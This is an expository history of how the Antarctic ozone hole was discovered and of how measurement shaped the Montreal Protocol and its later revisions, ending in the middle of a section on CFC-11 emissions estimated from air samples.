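Joseph Farman ran the Survey's ozone work from Cambridge. In the American Institute of Physics' *Interview of Joseph Farman* (1999), he says he spent no more than a couple of months at Halley. A popular retelling, Lawrence Hall of Science's *The Loss of ’84 and the Surprise of ’85*, places him at the instrument there in October 1983, but young observers read the instrument, and the full records usually took more than a year to reach England by ship.

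When the records reached Cambridge, they joined a backlog. About ten years of ozone data were waiting to be processed when Shanklin applied to the Survey in 1977. In the American Institute of Physics' *Interview of Jon Shanklin* (1999), he describes how typists entered the numbers from paper forms and he had to find out why some gave absurd results. A typist might have mistaken a 1 for a 7, or an observer might have written down the time on the station's clocks instead of universal time.

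Shanklin noticed the fall in ozone while preparing for an open day at the Survey. People were worried that spray cans and the exhaust from Concorde, the supersonic airliner, would damage the ozone layer. He thought this unlikely, so he compared a recent year with data from a decade or more before to reassure the visitors. The October values were clearly lower in the recent year. Shanklin places the open day in the late 1970s, but his interviewer, Steve Norton, dates it to 1983 or 1984. Norton also says that Shanklin showed him the placard from the day, where visitors could read that ozone had not changed. Shanklin had wanted to display the decline, but someone told him not to.

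Farman had a scientific reason for discounting one low October. The polar vortex broke up in mid-October in some years and later in others, letting in ozone-rich air, so the October average depended heavily on the date of the break-up. Farman and a colleague had reworked the whole British record up to 1976 and concluded that late summer and autumn, when ozone varies least, were the best seasons for finding a trend. They found slight declines, but the records from Halley and Faraday, the Survey's other long-running ozone station, did not match, so Farman attributed the declines to noise. Theorists also expected CFCs to act first in the upper stratosphere over the tropics. Farman's approach was sensible given what he knew, although it led him to look in the wrong place.

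He was also afraid of publishing a false result caused by an instrument fault. In his experience, a scientist who found a trend in Dobson data had usually made a mistake. He cited an Indian station where measured ozone had risen by 40 DU in ten years, probably because the instrument's optical wedge was deteriorating. When Shanklin brought him the low October readings, in 1983 by Farman's account, he asked for proof that the instrument at Halley was not drifting.

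A change of instrument added to the doubt, because it could have caused part of the recorded fall in ozone. In January 1982 Shanklin took a new Dobson, No. 123, to Halley to replace No. 31. The ship's schedule left only a fortnight to run the two side by side. The hut had room for only one instrument, so No. 123 stood outside on the snow at about −12°C. Running it in the cold showed that the manufacturer had misjudged how temperature affected the new prisms. After Shanklin corrected for this, the two instruments agreed. He was confident of the calibration only to about 10%, but the fall in October ozone was much larger than that.

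Farman remembered the swap differently. He thought the Survey had sent the new instrument partly to check the low values, and had run it beside the old one for a year. Shanklin says the Survey had mostly planned the purchase anyway, so that it could bring each station's instrument home in turn for an overhaul. Farman accepted his colleagues' version when Norton described it to him. His memory of other dates may be equally unreliable.

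Shanklin's three-page paper of 2 November 1984 plotted the monthly averages. Farman still found it unconvincing, but an advisory committee was about to visit and he wanted to know what he could tell it. On Sunday 11 November he called in Brian Gardiner, the third member of the team, and they went through the data sheets. They used the measurements taken directly from the sun, which are the most reliable, and checked the results of the lamp and wavelength tests.

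Comparing ozone before and after the polar night finally convinced Farman. For some 18 years, ozone had been about the same when the sun returned in spring as when it set in autumn. Now it was much lower in spring. An instrument fault could explain this only if the instrument read too low every October and correctly again by late summer, and the lamp tests showed no such seasonal change. He told the committee that Antarctic ozone had unquestionably changed and that he suspected CFCs. The members advised him to publish.

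Farman's caution was reasonable, since the Nimbus 7 instruments later drifted enough to look like a worldwide loss of ozone. He also said the case would have been confusing a year or two earlier, when ozone had fallen less. But his caution doesn't explain the whole delay. He said he was busy with other work and had lost daily contact with Gardiner and Shanklin, so he would ask Shanklin for the test results and not see him again for two weeks. Shanklin credits Gardiner with pressing Farman to get the paper out.

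### Chubachi's single year

Chubachi had published first. He measured ozone at Syowa from February 1982 to January 1983 and reported unusually low spring values in a poster at the Greek conference and in a Japanese journal. Martin Heimann writes in a comment on Schmidt's article that people at the conference told Chubachi to check his instrument's calibration.

Chubachi lacked a convincing earlier period to compare with his measurements. Observers had measured ozone at Syowa since 1966, but Shanklin considered the record too patchy to prove a decline. The station is also inside the polar vortex in some years and outside it in others, so low ozone there in spring could mean only that the vortex had moved. Farman, a rival, thought that Chubachi had reported remarkable values without recognising a systematic change. His judgement fits the evidence, because nobody could have established a trend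 from one year of measurements at such a site.

### What the satellite software did

The Nimbus 7 instruments, TOMS and SBUV, measured ultraviolet light, from which software calculated the amount of ozone. A small error in the measurement could cause a large error in the result, so the programmers stabilized the calculation by giving the software 21 standard profiles of how ozone typically varies with height. The profiles ranged from 200 to 650 DU of total ozone.

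If a reading implied a value well outside that range, the software set a quality flag to show that it could not interpret the reading reliably. Schmidt puts the lower threshold at 180 DU, which is compatible with Bhartia and McPeters's figure of 200 DU because they write that the software flagged values *far* outside the range of the profiles. The flagged readings stayed in the data.

The limits were a reasonable choice at the time. Scientists had built the profiles largely from balloon measurements, and no balloon had yet measured so little ozone. An earlier NASA satellite, launched in 1970, had occasionally measured lower values over Antarctica than anywhere else in the world, but nobody knew whether they were real.

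Ozone in October 1983 was low enough to set off a large number of flags. To get usable values, the NASA team extended the set of profiles downwards in a straight line. If *P*₂₅₀ and *P*₂₀₀ are the amounts of ozone at a given height in the two thinnest profiles, a new profile of 150 DU has

*P*₁₅₀ = *P*₂₀₀ − (*P*₂₅₀ − *P*₂₀₀)

A layer with 60 DU in the first profile and 45 DU in the second would get 30 DU in the new one. This assumes that ozone keeps thinning in the same pattern at lower totals, but chlorine destroys it mostly in the lower stratosphere, so the new profiles had the wrong shape there. The error in total ozone was small, however. The first map of the hole, for 1 October 1983, looks much like NASA's recent map for the same day, which used correct profiles.

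The flags also could not catch a trend, only an extreme value. Norton wondered why NASA had missed the decline in earlier years, when the satellite data already contained it. A likely answer is that a fall from 300 DU to, say, 220 DU would have stayed within the permitted range and set no flags. To notice it, someone would have had to compare one October with another. NASA's scientists had little reason to try, because both instruments had deteriorated within a year of launch and an international panel had judged them unfit for detecting the small changes that models predicted. NASA introduced a correction only around 1983.

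### The false reading from the South Pole

The NASA team first suspected a fault in the satellite, which was well past its design life of one year. The team soon ruled this out because the values outside the polar region were normal. It then turned to ground measurements, which the ozone data centre in Toronto collected from around the world and published in volumes called the Red Books. These included readings from the American station at the South Pole, which had measured ozone since 1961. NASA had used the station's data before to check its satellites. For October 1983, the station had reported about 300 DU, a normal value and nearly twice what the satellite had measured.

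The station's readings were wrong. Komhyr and two NOAA colleagues withdrew them in 1986, explaining that the observers had used the wrong wavelengths. Farman doubted this explanation. He told the American Institute of Physics that ozone hardly absorbs at those wavelengths, so the result should have been nonsense rather than a steady, believable 300 DU. He suggested that someone had set the instrument's stops wrongly or that a part had slipped. Norton had heard similar doubts from others. Farman was guessing without the station's records, so the cause remains uncertain, but he had no good evidence that the readings were correct.

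The South Pole was a poor place for this check even with a sound instrument. The sun stays so low there in early spring that, according to Shanklin, observers cannot take usable measurements until most of the hole has gone. The NASA team got a better test in October 1984, when the station sent it new readings directly. Those readings confirmed the satellite's low values, and the team submitted its abstract in December.

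Measurements from Halley could have settled the matter in the summer, but the Survey had not sent its recent data to Toronto. Farman said that the Survey had once supplied a complete tape of the reworked older data and intended to rework the rest before sending more. He saw little use in sending raw numbers that would change later, and he also admitted to some laziness. But even provisional values with errors of a few per cent would have been accurate enough to distinguish 300 DU from a figure below 180.

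NASA may also have had sources other than the South Pole. Shanklin looked through the Red Books for other Antarctic stations and found low values at Syowa and plausible but inconclusive declines at most of the others. It is unclear whether the Red Books covered those stations through October 1983 by the time NASA needed the data.

### Letters to the wrong office

On 10 October 1983, Shanklin wrote to Harry Bloxom at Wallops Island, a NASA centre that measured ozone with balloons and rockets. He asked whether satellite data could confirm the low values at Halley, and whether El Chichón, a volcano that had erupted the year before, might have caused them. Harvey Needleman, the head of the balloon branch, replied that the letter had gone to Alfred Holland, who worked on ozone measurements there. Bhartia and McPeters found no record that Holland contacted anyone at Goddard, where the satellite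 team worked.

In a January 2018 comment under Schmidt's article, Shanklin added that Wallops was a separate contact, for balloon flights from Faraday, and that he had also sent a query to NASA's Satellite Ozone Analysis Centre, which never replied. In his 1999 interview he had described only the letter to Wallops. Copies of that letter and its answer survive, but the query to the Centre is known only from his memory.

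According to his comment, the satellite centre also used to send the Survey a list of times when the satellite would pass over its stations, and the observers took extra ozone measurements at those times. They sent these to Cambridge by radio telex, and the Survey passed them on to NASA. If Halley was taking part in October 1983, someone at NASA received the measurements that the team at Goddard needed a few months later. Farman did not recall any comparison with the satellites before 1986, so this is uncertain too.

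A quick answer would not have helped Shanklin in 1983, because NASA had not yet processed that October's data. Bhartia and McPeters add that a value of 200 DU would not have surprised the team, since satellites had measured such values over Antarctica since 1970. The decline since the 1970s would have surprised them, but the letter does not seem to have described it. The letter would have been more useful the following summer, because the team would then have had two ground stations that disagreed, and a reason to question the South Pole station's data.

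### Three accounts of NASA's part

Schmidt reconstructed the events from documents and from statements by Bhartia and McPeters, who were members of the NASA team. Farman's most critical remarks come from a British Library interview that a reader quoted in a comment under Schmidt's article.

| Question | Bhartia and McPeters | Schmidt | Farman |
|---|---|---|---|
| When did NASA process the October 1983 data? | June 1984 | From August 1984 | No date, but NASA knew of the problem by about January 1985 |
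| How much did the software flag? | A large share of the Antarctic data | A large increase over earlier years | About 70% of the October data |
| Did anyone notice? | Yes, within hours | Yes, and the team investigated | Nobody was looking, and nobody was told how much |
| Did NASA delete the data? | No | No | No |
| What caused the delay? | A lack of ground data for comparison | Poor communication between groups | NASA paid nobody simply to look at the results |

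All three agree that NASA kept the data. Even Farman, who thought the arrangement mad, conceded that "at least they didn't delete it".

The conference abstract is the best evidence that NASA noticed the low values independently. Its title refers to "anomalously small ozone densities" in October 1983 and 1984, and the team submitted it in December 1984. *Nature* received the British paper only on Christmas Eve, so a leak from its referees is very unlikely to have prompted the abstract. The abstract also refutes the story that NASA looked at its data only after reading *Nature*. The difference between June and August matters little, since both are many months before the paper came out.

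It is harder to establish who knew how much data the software had flagged. Farman did not work at NASA and gave no source for his 70%. Bhartia and McPeters say that data managers found the problem within hours and analysed it within days, but they describe NASA's usual practice rather than citing a log or memo. They also have an interest in defending their team. Their account is more believable than Farman's on whether anyone noticed, because the abstract shows that someone did, but it doesn't show how quickly they noticed or how widely the news spread.

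A story Norton told Farman suggests that it did not spread far. Arlin Krueger, the scientist in charge of TOMS, had been to meetings where the processing team showed the instrument's low ozone values. When a colleague later mentioned refereeing a paper with impossible results, Krueger did not connect the paper with those values.

The myth probably comes largely from the order of publication. The British paper came out in May 1985, a newspaper printed the satellite image in November, and NASA's own paper followed in August 1986, using data the team had reprocessed with extra profiles for low ozone. Anyone who followed only the journals would conclude that NASA had rechecked its data only after the British found the hole. Schmidt admits that he had often told the story that way himself.

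### Which delays cost the most

NASA showed its maps in Prague 22 months after the measurements of October 1983. According to the dates given by Bhartia and McPeters, the team processed the data after about eight months, submitted the abstract six months later, and the conference took place eight months after that. The flags themselves delayed the work by a few days. The team could have avoided the last eight months by sending a short paper to a journal in December, as Farman did.

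Part of the processing delay was avoidable too. Bhartia and McPeters blame slow computers and the lack of digital links for moving the data. But Albert Fleig, who led the processing team, told Norton that NASA could have produced a result within six hours of a measurement, and took about six months because the staff had other work. The team would probably have worked faster if it had expected to find something.

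The British delay was longer. Suppose that October ozone at Halley fell steadily from 300 DU in 1977 to 200 DU in 1984, about 14 DU a year. The loss would have exceeded Shanklin's 10% margin for calibration error, 30 DU, in 1979 or 1980. The variable date of the vortex's break-up would have hidden the change for a few more years, but a group with its data up to date could plausibly have made the case by 1982. The backlog and the belief that October was the wrong month to look account for much of the delay after that. Shanklin saw one advantage in the backlog, because it led him to compare recent years directly with much older ones. Someone who had processed each year as it arrived might not have looked back so far.

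For the final year, the evidence points most strongly to weak contact between the Survey and NASA, as Schmidt also concludes. The Survey's failure to share its data was part of the same problem. By the summer of 1984, the Survey had a record of almost thirty years but feared that its instrument was at fault, and NASA had maps of the whole continent but no ground station data that matched them. If they had compared results in June, they could have removed both doubts 11 months before the *Nature* paper. The false South Pole reading did so much damage only because NASA had no Halley data to compare it with.

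Better contact between the two groups would not have revealed the hole in the late 1970s, when neither was looking for it. Scientists had good theoretical reasons to expect a slow loss, greatest at an altitude of around 40 kilometres, and they planned their searches accordingly. The range built into NASA's software reflected similar assumptions, but it did less harm, since a sudden increase in flagged values first drew the team's attention to Antarctica.

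## How measurement and the Montreal Protocol shaped each other

Governments began to restrict CFCs in the late 1970s on the basis of a prediction, before any instrument had shown a loss of ozone. They had to decide how much to spend to avoid damage that might take decades to confirm. Measurements influenced the Montreal Protocol most after governments had signed it.

### Action before any measured loss

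The prediction that CFCs would destroy ozone began with a measurement of CFCs rather than ozone. In the early 1970s the British scientist James Lovelock took a sensitive gas detector on a voyage to the Antarctic and found CFC-11 in the air all along the route. The amount roughly matched everything that industry had ever released, so hardly any of the gas could have broken down. Sherwood Rowland heard about this result. He and Mario Molina, at the University of California, Irvine, looked for whatever would eventually destroy the gas and found nothing near the ground that would. In *Nature* in June 1974, they concluded that CFCs would reach the stratosphere and destroy ozone there.

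Scientists had to calculate the size of the ozone loss from reaction rates measured in laboratories, and each revision of those rates changed the result. The US National Academy of Sciences estimated an eventual loss of about 7% in 1976, about 16% in 1979, 5 to 9% in 1982 and 2 to 4% in 1984.

Spray cans were the easiest use of CFCs to restrict. They accounted for about half of American consumption, and manufacturers could switch cheaply to other propellants or to pumps. Many Americans stopped buying CFC sprays before any national law required it. The United States banned most of them in 1978, and Sweden, Canada and Norway took similar steps. The European Community only asked for a 30% cut in aerosol use from the 1976 level. World production of the two main CFCs fell after 1974 but rose again in the 1980s, as industry used more of them for refrigeration, foams and cleaning electronics.

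The prediction also led governments to pay for measurements. In 1975 the US Congress directed NASA to study and monitor the upper atmosphere. Bhartia and McPeters write that NASA formed its Ozone Processing Team in 1976, two years before it launched Nimbus 7. The team that later mapped the ozone hole was already at work when the hole began to form.

On 22 March 1985, 20 countries and the European Community signed the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer. It contained no limits on CFCs because the two sides could not agree on them, and each proposed what it had already done at home. The United States, Canada and the Nordic countries wanted a ban on CFC sprays. The European Community wanted a cap on production capacity, which would have cost its producers little because they had capacity to spare.

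The negotiators could agree on measurement. Under Article 3, governments must cooperate in research and in systematic observation of the ozone layer, and make sure the data reach world data centres. An annex lists what they should observe, from the distribution of ozone to gases such as nitrous oxide and methane. The duty to share data addressed a weakness that had just delayed NASA by months, because it had no recent readings from Halley to compare with its own. The negotiators could hardly have known this, since *Nature* published the British paper eight weeks later.

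### Whether the ozone hole caused the treaty

In September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol. Industrialised countries agreed to freeze their production and consumption of five CFCs at 1986 levels from mid-1989, then cut them by 20% from mid-1993 and by 50% from mid-1998. UKRI describes the agreement only as a freeze and says the discovery of the ozone hole led directly to it.

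Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator of the Montreal Protocol, maintained in *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991) that the delegates left the Antarctic ozone hole out of their negotiations because nobody had yet explained it. He said they relied on models of what CFCs would do to the whole ozone layer. On his account, the treaty was a precaution against a future loss. He knew the talks better than almost anyone, but he also had an interest in presenting the result as diplomatic foresight.

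Karen Litfin, a political scientist, argued in *Ozone Discourses* (1994) that the ozone hole influenced the delegates even though they had agreed to ignore it. The models had failed to predict such a large loss of ozone, which made waiting for better models look less sensible. Edward Parson, in *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), gave more weight to the international scientific assessment that NASA, WMO and other bodies published in 1986. About 150 scientists worked on it, and it gave negotiators from different countries a common set of findings. Before that, each side had cited its own experts.

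The order of events is compatible with all three accounts. Governments could not agree on any limits in March 1985 but agreed on a 50% cut two and a half years later. The hole and the findings of the 1986 assessment both became known in between, and American producers dropped their opposition to an international limit in 1986. Benedick is probably right that the delegates did not use the hole as an argument. Litfin's claim is harder to test because it concerns what they were thinking, but news of the hole probably affected them.

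Rowland borrowed NASA's first map of the ozone hole at a scientific meeting in Salzburg in August 1985 and gave it to the *New York Times*, which printed it that November, nearly two years before the Montreal Protocol was signed. Bhartia and McPeters consider it arguable that the hole had no direct influence on the signing, but they have no doubt that it helped the public and policymakers accept the phase-out of profitable and useful chemicals.

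According to UKRI, the consultancy Deloitte estimated in 2015 that the Protocol would have come five to ten years later if the British team had not found the hole when it did. Gavin Schmidt thinks that NASA, the South Pole group or the Japanese would have found it soon enough, with similar effects on the negotiations. The dates support him, since NASA already had its own evidence and showed its maps three months after the British paper came out. Without that paper, NASA's talk might have attracted less attention at first, as Chubachi's poster had. But a delay of five years or more would have required almost everyone to overlook a continent-sized hole until the 1990s.

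### How scientists established the cause

By 1986 scientists were debating whether CFCs, winds or the sun had caused the Antarctic ozone hole. If the cause was winds or the sun, cutting CFC production would not close the hole. Each explanation predicted a different mixture of gases inside it.

The British team blamed chlorine from CFCs, and Susan Solomon and colleagues then proposed that polar clouds activated the chlorine. Other scientists thought that air movements had changed, so that ozone-poor air was rising into the stratosphere. A third explanation was that strong solar activity around 1980 had produced ozone-destroying nitrogen oxides high in the atmosphere.

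Farman did not believe the explanation based on air movements. In an interview quoted in a comment under Schmidt's article, he said that upper-air observations showed no shift in winds or temperatures during the five years of dramatic ozone loss. In 1986, Solomon led an expedition that measured gases from the ground at McMurdo, an American station. The results supported the chlorine explanation, but ground instruments could not track the reactions inside the hole.

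In August and September 1987, NASA brought about 150 scientists and support staff to Punta Arenas in southern Chile for the Airborne Antarctic Ozone Experiment. A converted DC-8 airliner flew below the hole, and the ER-2, a research version of the U-2 spy plane, flew into it at about 18 kilometres. Their instruments measured gases whose expected levels differed between the three explanations.

| Proposed cause | Expected inside the hole | Found in 1987 |
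|---|---|---|
| Chlorine activated on cloud particles | Much chlorine monoxide, few nitrogen oxides | About 100 times the normal amount of chlorine monoxide, few nitrogen oxides |
| Air rising from below | Much nitrous oxide, which is abundant near the ground | Little nitrous oxide, a sign that the air had sunk |
| Nitrogen oxides from an active sun | Many nitrogen oxides, with most of the loss higher up | Few nitrogen oxides, with most of the loss in the lower stratosphere |

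The chlorine monoxide measurements were the most persuasive. On 23 August the ER-2 found high levels as it entered the cold air of the vortex, but ozone was still about the same inside as outside. On 16 September chlorine monoxide again rose to about 1 part per billion at the edge of the vortex, and this time ozone fell there, from about 2.5 to 1 part per million. Even small rises in one gas coincided with dips in the other.

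A single flight in September would have shown only that chlorine monoxide and ozone varied together, which could happen if the vortex separated two kinds of air. The August flight made that explanation much less likely, because the chlorine monoxide was there before the ozone disappeared.

The amount of chlorine monoxide also had to be large enough to explain the speed of the loss. In the main reaction over Antarctica, two molecules of chlorine monoxide have to meet, so

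rate of ozone loss ∝ [ClO]²

where [ClO] is the concentration of chlorine monoxide. Twice as much of it therefore destroys ozone four times as fast, and a hundred times as much destroys it ten thousand times as fast. At the levels measured by the ER-2, the reaction could remove around 2% of the ozone each day, enough to halve it in about five weeks of sunlight. This roughly matched the loss that the scientists observed.

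The Antarctic winter had always been cold enough for polar clouds, and chlorine was what had changed.

The ER-2's 16 September flight took place on the day governments signed the Protocol in Montreal. NASA announced the results two weeks later, so the campaign cannot have influenced the original terms.

### How findings lead to new controls

The delegates in Montreal expected to learn more, and included in the treaty a procedure for revising its limits. Article 6 requires governments to assess their controls, starting in 1990 and at least every four years after that, using the available scientific, environmental, technical and economic information. At least a year before each assessment, they must convene panels of experts, who report within a year of being convened.

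Three panels now do this work. The Scientific Assessment Panel covers the atmosphere, the Environmental Effects Assessment Panel covers the harm from ultraviolet light, and the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel examines substitutes and costs. IISD, a research institute that follows environmental negotiations, describes how reports from all three informed the talks in 2024.

Governments can respond by adjusting the treaty or amending it. An adjustment changes the limits on a substance the treaty already lists. Governments try to reach consensus on an adjustment but can adopt it by a qualified majority. It then binds every member automatically after about six months, including any that voted against it. Adding a new substance requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. Without adjustments, every tightening of the CFC limits would have had to wait for dozens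 of national parliaments to ratify it.

### From the Ozone Trends Panel to London

NASA set up the Ozone Trends Panel in October 1986, together with NOAA, WMO and other organisations. The panel, which was not one of the treaty's panels, compared the satellite and Dobson records, and more than 100 scientists took part.

The panel announced its conclusions on 15 March 1988. After allowing for the solar cycle and other natural variations, it found that ozone between 30° and 64° north had fallen by 1.7 to 3.0% from 1969 to 1986, with winter losses of up to 6.2%. Unlike the Antarctic hole, this loss was over North America, Europe and much of Asia. The panel concluded that man-made chlorine was the main cause of the hole. It was more cautious about the north, where CFCs might account for all or only part of the loss.

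DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, reacted to the panel's findings within days. Early in March its chairman, Richard Heckert, had told three American senators that the evidence did not justify a dramatic reduction in emissions. On 24 March the company announced that it would stop making CFCs. It had already accepted international limits and may have expected to sell the substitutes, but the timing is strong evidence that the findings changed its mind about a full phase-out.

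According to NOAA (2022), the atmospheric scientist Mack McFarland left the agency's laboratory in 1983 to help DuPont interpret research on ozone depletion, and he later took part in many of the treaty's assessments. His involvement risked softening the assessments, but it also made their findings harder for the company to dismiss.

The cuts agreed in Montreal would not have stopped chlorine from building up. If *B* is the amount of a CFC in the air, *E* the yearly emissions and *T* the gas's lifetime in years, the amount changes by

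d*B*/d*t* = *E* − *B*/*T*

CFC-12 survives for about 100 years, so the atmosphere removes about 1% of it a year. In the mid-1980s the amount in the air was growing by about 4% a year, so annual emissions equalled about 5% of that amount. To keep the level steady, emissions would have had to fall to 1%, a cut of 80%. With a 50% cut, they would still have equalled 2.5% of the original amount, and the gas would have kept accumulating until it reached two and a half times its original level.

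People could not have guessed two of the numbers in this calculation, the growth rate and the lifetime, and had to measure them. Together, the measurements showed that even if every country obeyed a treaty that halved emissions, the ozone layer could still be exposed to more chlorine each year.

The first panels convened under Article 6 were still completing their reports when governments meeting in Helsinki declared, in May 1989, that they would phase out CFCs by 2000. The panels were more useful in showing how to achieve that goal than in setting it. The technology panel, which included engineers from companies that used CFCs, concluded that countries could cut consumption by at least 95% by 2000.

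Governments adopted the new schedule in London in June 1990.

| Cut from the 1986 level | Date agreed in Montreal, 1987 | Date agreed in London, 1990 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | Mid-1998 | 1995 |
| 85% | None | 1997 |
| 100% | None | 2000 |

From 1990 to the end of 2009, the Montreal schedule would have allowed each industrialised country to produce a total of about 13 times its 1986 output of CFCs. The London schedule allowed about 6.5 times, and no production after that. Both schedules gave developing countries more time. The London meeting also amended the protocol to cover other chemicals, including carbon tetrachloride and the solvent methyl chloroform. In 1992, after further evidence of ozone loss, governments brought the end of CFC production in industrialised countries forward to 1996.

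The London agreement came 27 months after the Trends Panel's announcement. Governments could move so quickly because the observed losses were larger than expected and because Arosa and other stations had been measuring for decades.

### How experts produced the 2026 assessment

The assessments now follow a fixed routine. In 2023 governments chose areas of focus for the panels' 2026 reports. SilverLining's *Updates from 35th Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol (MOP35)* (2023) describes growing interest at that meeting in stratospheric aerosol injection, a proposal to cool the Earth by spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere. The particles could damage ozone much as volcanic droplets do. SilverLining is an advocacy group with an interest in the subject, but the 2026 assessment does cover aerosol injection, along with trends in ozone and the gases that destroy it.

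Four scientists lead the assessment. Lucy Carpenter is from the University of York, David Fahey from NOAA, Kenneth Jucks from NASA and Bonfils Safari from the University of Rwanda. NOAA published a timetable of the work:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 2024 | Scientists comment on a discussion paper; the organisers appoint lead authors |
| April 2025 | Authors submit rough drafts and meet in York |
| September to October 2025 | Outside experts review the first full draft |
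| April 2026 | Outside experts review the second draft |
| 1 June 2026 | Deadline for journals to have accepted all the papers cited |
| 20–24 July 2026 | The panel reviews the executive summary in Geneva |
| September 2026 | The organisers submit the executive summary |
| 31 December 2026 | The organisers submit the full report |

Two rounds of outside review reduce the risk that a few authors will impose their own views, but they also slow the report. A discovery that scientists submit to a journal in the summer of 2026 will normally wait for the next edition, in 2030, unless the panel reports on it separately. The Trends Panel announced its conclusions months before its full report was ready, which is harder to do under this timetable.

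NOAA describes the 2022 edition of the executive summary as policy-relevant scientific information. The summary is meant to show governments what would follow from their choices, and it leaves the decisions to them. This helps the panel keep the trust of governments that disagree with one another, but it also lets them accept a finding without acting on it.

The Montreal Protocol exempts feedstocks, but the 2022 assessment showed that their emissions were larger than expected (International Ozone Commission, *World Ozone Day 2026*, 2026). In 2025, governments postponed a decision on feedstocks (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025*, 2025).

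When governments met in Kigali, Rwanda, in November 2026, the scientific and technology panels presented an update on HFC-23, a very strong greenhouse gas that is a by-product of making a common refrigerant. Emissions estimated from air measurements do not match those that countries report, and this gap had already caused one of the more contentious debates of the 2025 meeting, according to IISD. In Kigali, governments encouraged countries to voluntarily share emissions estimates from observations and asked for more scientific analysis, the Ozone Secretariat reports. They could not agree on arrangements for new monitoring stations in regions that have few, many of them in the Global South. The Vienna Convention's duty of systematic observation is more than forty years old, and governments are still arguing about who should pay for it and under what rules.

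### What else made the Protocol work

The treaty's supporters usually credit several causes. Rockström, González and Zaelke (2025), in *How the Montreal Protocol Put the Stratospheric Ozone Layer on the Path*, name scientists, consumer boycotts, public policy and technical innovation. González used to head the Ozone Secretariat, so he knows the treaty well but is not a neutral judge of it. Shanklin told UKRI that politicians acted quickly because they could see a picture of the hole, alternatives to CFCs were available, and the word "cancer" made ozone loss a public health issue.

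He is right about alternatives for spray cans, but CFCs were harder to replace in refrigeration. DuPont had largely stopped looking for substitutes around 1980, when strict regulation seemed unlikely, and resumed the work in 1986. It knew of suitable chemicals but needed several years and a reason to build the factories. As long as CFCs stayed cheap, few customers would have paid more for something else. The Protocol gave companies a reason to build, so the availability of substitutes was partly a result of the treaty as well as a cause of its success.

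Few companies made CFCs, and DuPont alone accounted for about a quarter of world production. Governments could therefore control the gases at the factory, without supervising millions of refrigerator owners. The Protocol also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed outside it, which discouraged producers from moving abroad and importing countries from refusing to join.

Developing countries had caused little of the damage, but their consumption was growing and could have offset much of the cuts made elsewhere. China and India did not sign the Protocol in 1987. In London, governments created the Multilateral Fund, through which richer countries pay for poorer ones to switch to other chemicals. It began with $160 million for three years, and donors promised up to $80 million more if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. No measurement could have brought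 them in, because both countries could accept the science and still object to paying for a problem that others had caused.

The Fund now mainly supports cuts in hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced CFCs in many products. HFCs do not harm the ozone layer but are strong greenhouse gases. Governments agreed to reduce them in the Kigali Amendment of 2016. The Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026) counts 91 countries with approved plans for the first stage, at a cost of $174.5 million. It reports that world production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024. The ozone instruments cannot show whether this part of the treaty is working, so governments have to rely on national reports and measurements of HFCs.

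The Fund is getting less money. In Kigali, donors agreed on $695 million for 2027 to 2029, including $335 million left unspent from earlier years. KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026) gives the previous total as $965 million. It also cites an estimate by the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, that developing countries would need at least $1.23 billion. The Ozone Secretariat calls the agreed amount adequate.

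Measurement mattered most between 1988 and 1990, when governments went from halving CFC production to ending it. The ozone losses that the Trends Panel reported, and the proof that chlorine caused the ozone hole, are the best explanation for that change, since the number of producers had not changed and most substitutes were still in development. Measurement explains less about China's decision to join the Protocol or the spray-can bans, which came before anyone had observed ozone loss.

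Nitrous oxide shows that measurement can achieve little without the other conditions. In 2009, NOAA scientists calculated that its emissions were damaging the ozone layer more than those of any other single substance. Much of it comes from fertilised soil, so there is no small group of companies to regulate and no simple replacement. At a negotiating session in July 2026, Lesotho proposed only that the panels provide more information on nitrous oxide, which it described as the last ozone-depleting substance outside the treaty's controls. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin, Lesotho withdrew the proposal immediately after presenting it. The delegates had a heated debate anyway, and some argued that the gas was outside the scope of the Protocol.

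## How air samples exposed unreported CFC-11 emissions

The Montreal Protocol relies on governments to report how much of each controlled substance their companies produce. A government can leave out a factory it doesn't know about or doesn't want to declare, but its gas still leaks into the air and spreads around the world. By 2010 the reported production of CFC-11, once widely used in spray cans and to make insulating foam, had fallen almost to zero. But in 2018 scientists who measured the air showed that much more CFC-11 was escaping than the reports could explain.

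### Two records of the same gas

Reported production and measured emissions differ even when every report is accurate, because CFC-11 stays in foam and old equipment for decades before it escapes. Scientists call this stored gas the bank. Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018), in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, cite an estimate of 1.42 million tonnes for 2008, mostly in foam. With no new production, the bank shrinks and so should the emissions. They compared the two records (in thousands of tonnes):

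| Year | Reported production | Emissions estimated from the air |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 31.8 | 54.4 |
| 2006 | 10.9 | 50.8 |
| 2010 | 0.4 | 51.1 |
| 2012 | 0.3 | 50.9 |
| 2014 | 0.1 | 68.9 |
| 2016 | Not yet available | 68.0 |

Two networks supply the measurements. NOAA and its partners fill pairs of flasks with air about once a week at 12 remote sites, from Alert in Arctic Canada to the South Pole, and analyse the samples in Boulder. Automatic instruments at some sites also analyse the air there. The Advanced Global Atmospheric Gases Experiment (AGAGE) grew out of a programme that began at five stations in 1978 and now runs nine stations with identical instruments. The networks regularly compare their results, and their CFC-11 values differ by only about 1 part per trillion (ppt), or 0.5%.

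### From a falling mole fraction to yearly emissions

The equation that showed why halving emissions would not stop CFCs from accumulating also works in reverse. If *B* is the amount of CFC-11 in the air and *T* its lifetime in years, the yearly emissions *E* are

*E* = d*B*/d*t* + *B*/*T*

The first term is the measured change in the amount, which is negative when the gas is declining. The second is the amount that sunlight destroys each year, nearly all of it in the stratosphere.

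To get an answer in tonnes, scientists need to know how much gas corresponds to 1 ppt. The atmosphere contains about 1.8 × 10²⁰ moles of air, and a mole of CFC-11 weighs 137 grams, so 1 ppt is about 24,700 tonnes. Between 2002 and 2012 the average mole fraction was about 247 ppt, and it fell by 2.1 ppt a year. With a lifetime of 57.5 years, which Montzka and colleagues took from an atmospheric model, this gives

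*E* = −2.1 + 247/57.5 ≈ 2.2 ppt a year ≈ 54,000 tonnes a year

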